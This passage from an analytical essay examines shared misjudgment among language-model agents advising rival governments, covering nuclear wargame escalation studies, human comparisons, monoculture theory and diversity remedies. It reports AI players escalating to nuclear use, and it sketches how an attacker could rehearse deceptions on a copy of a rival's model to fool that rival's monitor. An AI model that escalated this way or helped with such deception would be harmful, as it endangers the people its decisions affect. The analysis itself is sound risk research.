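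League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, propose that the goals set by the game may be responsible. They had AI players represent two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. Giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons did not lead to war either. But when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

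League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they acknowledge can't settle the question. Their players could also describe any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson don't know which of these differences kept the first two versions peaceful. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the way players choose their moves.

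None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. The four models Chupilkin tested played the same basic game but had war rates from 0% to 95%, so the rules can't be the whole cause. A fixed temperament can't be the whole cause either, because Sonnet went from never fighting to always fighting after being told when the game would end. A list of moves also seems unlikely to be enough to cause escalation, since Sonnet chose from a list of two and still avoided war.

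The role of the training text is harder to test because every model has learned from similar text. Payne's three models may have refused to concede because of their training text, but the rules of the game could explain the refusal equally well. League and Dawson give a more telling example from their own tests. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation. The players seemed to repeat the historical record instead of responding to the game. Two opposing agents that did this in a modern crisis could both follow the same historical precedent, even if it did not fit.

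A change in how a scenario is described can also affect many models in the same way. In Adl and Williams (2026), *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in a dispute over Greenland. When the scenario raised the possibility of American coercion, the share of escalatory actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%. All eight models became more escalatory, though the increase was slight for Claude Opus 4.7 and about twelve times as large for Kimi K2.6. A version that stressed international law had a rate of 10.9%, close to the original, so it does not show that legal language would reduce escalation in a scenario that also contained a threat.

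These figures need caution because Adl and Williams classify about one in eight of the underlying games as mock runs, which contained no real answers from the models. The study also did not test any model against a copy of itself. If the common shift is real, opponents running different models could still become more aggressive together when given the same alarming description of events.

Running one model many times will not reveal a bias of this kind. As League and Dawson point out, repetition measures a model's behaviour precisely but can't show whether that behaviour is reasonable. Self-play has the same limitation, since both sides have the bias. Detecting it requires an outside standard, and the most obvious one is what people do in the same situation.

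### Comparisons with human players

Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario's description strongly affected them.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in four simulations that American universities had used for teaching. Three concerned international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. The international simulations had two rounds. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action from a list. The models received the same briefings and lists.

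In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, and Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched them most often. In the second round, the range fell to 16% to 33%. The models also agreed less with one another as the scenarios developed. Models' first reactions to a crisis may be more alike than their later ones, which matters if the first reaction is an attack.

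Solopova and colleagues measured overall agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The six models scored 0.41, and adding the students' choices lowered the score to 0.39. This small drop understates how much the students differed from the models, because most of the comparisons in the second score are still between models. If the score is roughly an average over pairs, agreement between a model and the students was about 0.34. The models agreed only somewhat more with each other than with the students.

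The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and did not seem especially warlike. But all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as did the students. Some escalation may therefore be a normal response to how these scenarios develop, and escalation in a simulation does not by itself show that a model has misjudged anything.

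The students are also an imperfect standard because they were not experienced officials. The comparison uses only one human choice for each decision, so it doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. If that figure were well below 0.41, two governments advised by different models would be more likely to make the same choice than two governments advised by people. A figure close to 0.41 would mean that the models agree no more than people who read the same briefing.

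## What reduces shared misjudgment, and what diversity costs

The obvious way to reduce shared errors is to use different models. But most buyers want the most accurate model they can get, so many choose the same one, even when they would all do better with different ones.

### Why users converge on one model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows how this can happen in hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants either with its own human assessor or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

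Suppose one applicant on a long list is excellent and the others are worth nothing to either firm. A human assessor ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, and otherwise at a random place in the list. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant.

| | Other firm uses its assessor | Other firm uses the algorithm |
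|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its assessor | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 35% chance of hiring the excellent applicant, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their assessors. Two assessors both overlook the applicant a quarter of the time, so one of the firms hires the applicant in 75% of cases. With a shared algorithm, both firms overlook the applicant 30% of the time, so one of them hires the applicant in only 70% of cases.

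In this example, both firms switch to the algorithm once it is right more than two-thirds of the time, but sharing it makes them better off only if it is right more than three-quarters of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a gap exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant in either ranking must be better on average than the one in second place. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

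The proof raises the algorithm's accuracy until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own assessor. If the rival also returned to its own assessor, the firm would do better, because a less accurate rival leaves more good applicants available. So both firms would gain by returning to their assessors together, but neither would gain by doing so alone.

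The conditions hold for some standard models of ranking errors but not others. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. The losses in the paper's worked examples are also small. In one, the firms lose about 4% of the total value, and in another each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552.

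### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms that each choose their advice selfishly still together get at least half the total value that the best possible combination of choices would give them. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.)

The proof divides the people hired under the best combination into two groups. Under the selfish choices, earlier firms have already hired the first group, so their value is not lost. People in the second group are still available to the firms that would hire them under the best combination. Each of those firms could have done at least as well on average by switching to the advice it would use in that combination, and since it chose not to, it must already be getting at least that much. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the best total,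 so the selfish total is at least half of the best total.

The limit of one half is reassuring for hiring but much less so for conflict, where a bad decision can lead to war rather than an unproductive employee. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already shown that if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it brings in, sharing an algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one, and the limit then no longer applies.

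The limit also assumes that advice ranks any two applicants correctly at least as often as incorrectly. If the correct order is only half as likely as the wrong one, Kleinberg and colleagues can guarantee only a fifth of the best possible total. If there is no restriction on how the advice can be wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The assumption fails for two governments whose agents usually mistake a certain kind of drill for an attack.

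Governments also have an incentive to converge on the same agents. A ministry that buys the most accurate agent makes fewer mistakes of its own and has little reason to ask whether its rival has bought the same one.

### Choosing models by their errors

A buyer who wants models that make different errors has to measure those errors, since different suppliers may sell closely related models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) measured the errors of 12 models, now outdated, on 80% of a set of yes-or-no medical questions and tested teams of models on the rest.

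Choosing models by accuracy alone produced a team with four from OpenAI. Turkmen and colleagues instead added one model at a time, always the one whose answers gave the most new information about the right answer. In one run, this produced a team of two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. Teams of five chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Teams chosen by a cruder method that penalised all overlap were wrong about 17.3% of the time, because they included models that were right on only two-thirds of the questions.

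The gain is small, and the same paper shows why adding more models would not increase it much. If every model has accuracy α, and the models' underlying tendencies to err all correlate at ρ, then even an unlimited number of models will be wrong at a rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ).

With an accuracy of 80% and a ρ of 0.55, the average in the medical test, this is about 13%. Lowering ρ to 0.4 would reduce it to about 9%. (This ρ is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves.)

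This kind of selection requires questions with known answers, which a government does not have for future invasions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used file compression to try to predict overlap in models' errors from ordinary text. A compressor stores a repeated pattern only once, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. They used this to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, after correcting for how often each character appears. They then used ten separate tests to measure how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer.

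The overlap in mistakes, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.167 for pairs whose texts shared the most patterns and 0.086 for pairs whose texts shared the fewest. Similarity of meaning predicted almost none of the overlap, which was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. Comparing text patterns could help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but even the pairs with the fewest shared patterns made the same mistakes more often than expected by chance.

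Giving one model several prompts is a poor substitute for using different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the choice of model had the largest effect on whether AI-written programs failed together, while the prompt had almost none. The failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, which a crisis is likely to produce.

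### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended their calculation to programs that developers write by deliberately different methods. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances that programs written by methods A and B fail on input x, then

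P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, two models were each wrong 60% of the time on the same 20 hard cases and 5% of the time on the rest, so both were wrong in 7.4 cases on average. If each model had a different set of 20 hard cases, with no overlap, both would be wrong in about 1.4. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 2.6.

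In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubted that this result would be very useful in practice. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, and the one example they cited came from a rather contrived experiment. They still expected different methods to reduce joint failures somewhat, as long as the methods are equally reliable.

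Diversity can make shared errors more common if one method is much worse. A coin toss is independent of every model, but if it replaced one of the two models in the example, both judgments would be wrong in 8 cases, up from 7.4.

Diversity can also make a majority vote worse. Suppose three models are each wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and each pair is wrong together in a different 5. Two of the three models, and therefore the vote, are then wrong in 15 cases. A vote among three identical models would be wrong in only 10.

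For a border monitor, a different method could be a fixed rule that compares the number of railway wagons with last year's. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends a similar mix for investment, combining agents built on several foundation models with optimisers that follow fixed formulas. A fixed rule will miss many things a language model would notice, but it is not trained on the same accounts of past invasions.

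### Training several models on one dataset

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) finds that a developer with only one dataset can sometimes train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case, depending on why they fail.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. If a model gets a case wrong because of an unlucky choice, training it again on the same data with new random choices may well fix the mistake. Let q be the chance that one training run gets the case wrong, and let d be the chance that two runs with the same random choices but different data disagree about it. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √d of possible datasets, the chance that k separate runs all get the case wrong is at most

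(2q + √d)ᵏ.

If q is 0.1 and d is 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, three models will all be wrong at most 2.7% of the time. Three copies of a single model would all be wrong 10% of the time on average.

Training models with new random choices doesn't help if the data contain nothing about the case. Suppose spring medical drills make up 1% of all exercises and look like invasions to a model trained without any examples of them. A dataset of 100 exercises has a 37% chance of containing none of these drills, and every model trained on it may make the same mistake. The developer needs about 460 exercises to reduce that chance to 1%, however many models it trains. Cohen and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid this need for more data in general.

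A developer with enough data can train each model on a separate part of it. This makes the models' errors on any given case independent, but each model learns from fewer examples and may be less accurate. In one idealised setting, Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves are less likely to both be wrong on a case than any single model trained on all the data is to be wrong.

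A common foundation model removes part of this benefit. Suppose a foundation model has an even chance of being good. Models fine-tuned from a good one never get a certain kind of case wrong, and models fine-tuned from a bad one get it wrong 20% of the time, so each model is wrong 10% of the time on average. Two models built on separate foundation models are both wrong 1% of the time, but two built on the same one are both wrong 2% of the time, even if they are fine-tuned independently.

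These results are mathematical and cover yes-or-no judgments with a definite right answer. They do not show how much such training would reduce shared errors among language-model agents.

### Different evidence and outside facts

Using different models doesn't help much if they all read the same false report, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out for groups of voting agents. Separate sources can help even when the agents are copies of one model, as in the earlier example where one monitor had satellite images and another had radio intercepts.

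The agents must also interpret their evidence separately. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent is a useful check on a program only if it does not adopt the first agent's understanding of the task, for example by reading that agent's code or explanation. A second border monitor should therefore see the raw images before it sees the first monitor's warning.

Small changes to the input can expose some errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, then ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. A ministry could crop an image differently or change the order of the reports. If the alarm disappears, it probably depended on an irrelevant detail, but if it remains, it may be correct or may come from a mistake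 that these changes don't expose.

Repeating or rewording a question can't reveal such a belief, so the ministry has to compare the agent's past estimates with what happened. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that answers to legal questions are likely to improve through better models or through tying answers to legal sources, not through consensus.

An average bias is fairly easy to measure this way. With about 400 forecasts of separate events, a ministry could estimate its agent's average error to within about 5 percentage points and subtract it from future forecasts. The events would have to be more recent than the agent's training data.

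Rare failures are much harder to measure. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 decisions without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails at most once in a thousand. At one decision a day, that would take more than 12 years. They also advise treating a program as new after every change, and developers often replace models within months.

Correcting only one side's agent does not always help peace, because it can shrink the range of possible deals, as in the earlier bargaining example.

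### Remedies between opponents

Rival governments can't choose their models together, so they need other ways to limit the harm from shared misjudgment. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from experiments on related problems.

Communication is the best-supported remedy, since letting the agents exchange messages made war less common in Chupilkin's games. A bare denial can't correct a false alarm, but evidence that is hard to fake can do more. Suppose a government sees its rival's troops moving and puts the chance of an attack, rather than a drill, at 26%. The rival then admits observers who would report a drill 95% of the time if it is one, but only 10% of the time if an attack is coming. If they report a drill, the estimate falls to about 4%. Human observers also provide evidence that hasn't passed through either side's model.

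Private random numbers and agreed roles can prevent collisions in games like chicken. Two governments might agree, for example, that whichever moved its forces last will pull them back first. But randomness is harmful in a stag hunt, where both sides do best by making the same peaceful choice, so a government would need to know which kind of crisis it is in before making its agent less predictable.

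Testing an agent only against its own copies can be misleading, as the estimate for Claude Sonnet against GPT-5 showed, but also testing it against other models takes many more games. Ten models can form 55 pairings, including each model with itself. A tester needs about 300 games without a war to be 95% confident that a pairing leads to war less than 1% of the time, so testing all 55 would take about 16,500 games, and more after each update.

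### Would rivals disclose their models' lineage?

A useful disclosure would name the exact base model, the main sources of fine-tuning data and any other models whose output the developer used in training. A ministry could demand this from its own supplier but not from a rival. Reid and colleagues note that controls spanning several organisations depend on shared rules, and hostile governments may have few.

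They also have a strong reason to keep secret which model they use. Suppose A has 500 ideas for disguising an attack as a drill, each with a 1% chance of fooling any particular model. If A doesn't know which model B uses, it has to pick one idea without testing it on that model. If A knows that B uses the same model as its own agent, it can try all 500 on that agent and expect to find about five that work. Those will probably work on B's agent too, unless B's instructions or private intelligence give the attack away.

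Knowing that two agents share a model could also calm a crisis. If A's analysts discover that their agent has mistaken a drill for an invasion, and know that B's agent runs on the same model, they have reason to think B is mobilising because of a similar mistake. Agents with credible information about their similarity may also cooperate more easily. But a false disclosure could be worse than none, since some models rely on similarity scores that carry no information.

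Much depends on whether both parties know that their models match. If only A knows, A can exploit B, while B can't recognise A's mistakes as ones its own agent would make. If both know, they can allow for shared mistakes, but each also knows that the other can rehearse deceptions on its own copy. That gives both a reason to secretly switch models, so voluntary disclosure between rivals seems unlikely to last.

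More limited arrangements might be easier to accept. A neutral body could run both agents on the same set of cases and report only how often they were wrong together. A developer that supplied both governments could update their agents at different times, so a faulty update would not reach both at once. Both governments would have to trust the neutral body or the developer, and each would learn something about the other's agent even from a report of high overlap.

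### What diversity costs

Diversity often means accepting a less accurate model. The two governments' shared model gives both of them a false alarm in 10 springs out of 100. If they switched to unrelated models that each give a false alarm in 15, both governments would receive one in the same spring about 2 times in 100 instead of 10, but at least one government would receive one in about 28 springs instead of 10.

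If one frightened government can start a crisis alone, the unrelated models are as safe as the shared one only if each is wrong in no more than about 5 springs. If it takes two frightened governments, each model could be wrong in as many as 31 springs and the unrelated models would still be safer. These figures optimistically assume that the unrelated models' errors are fully independent.

Diversity also takes money and effort, because someone has to develop and test each version. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second version of a program masked about 70% of the first one's failures. But they found too little evidence to say whether multi-version systems are more reliable than a single program built with the same total effort.

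Keeping developers apart can even create errors. Airbus used deliberately different software in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. Separate teams would have required limits on discussion between software and system engineers, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements.

Opponents face the further problem that different models may find each other harder to predict, as GPT-5.2's misreading of Claude in Payne's games suggests.

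Agents that differ also have less reason to cooperate. Suppose each agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Two copies that see a 90% chance of choosing alike would both hold back, but two unrelated models that see a 40% chance would both attack. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested responded to similarity roughly this way.
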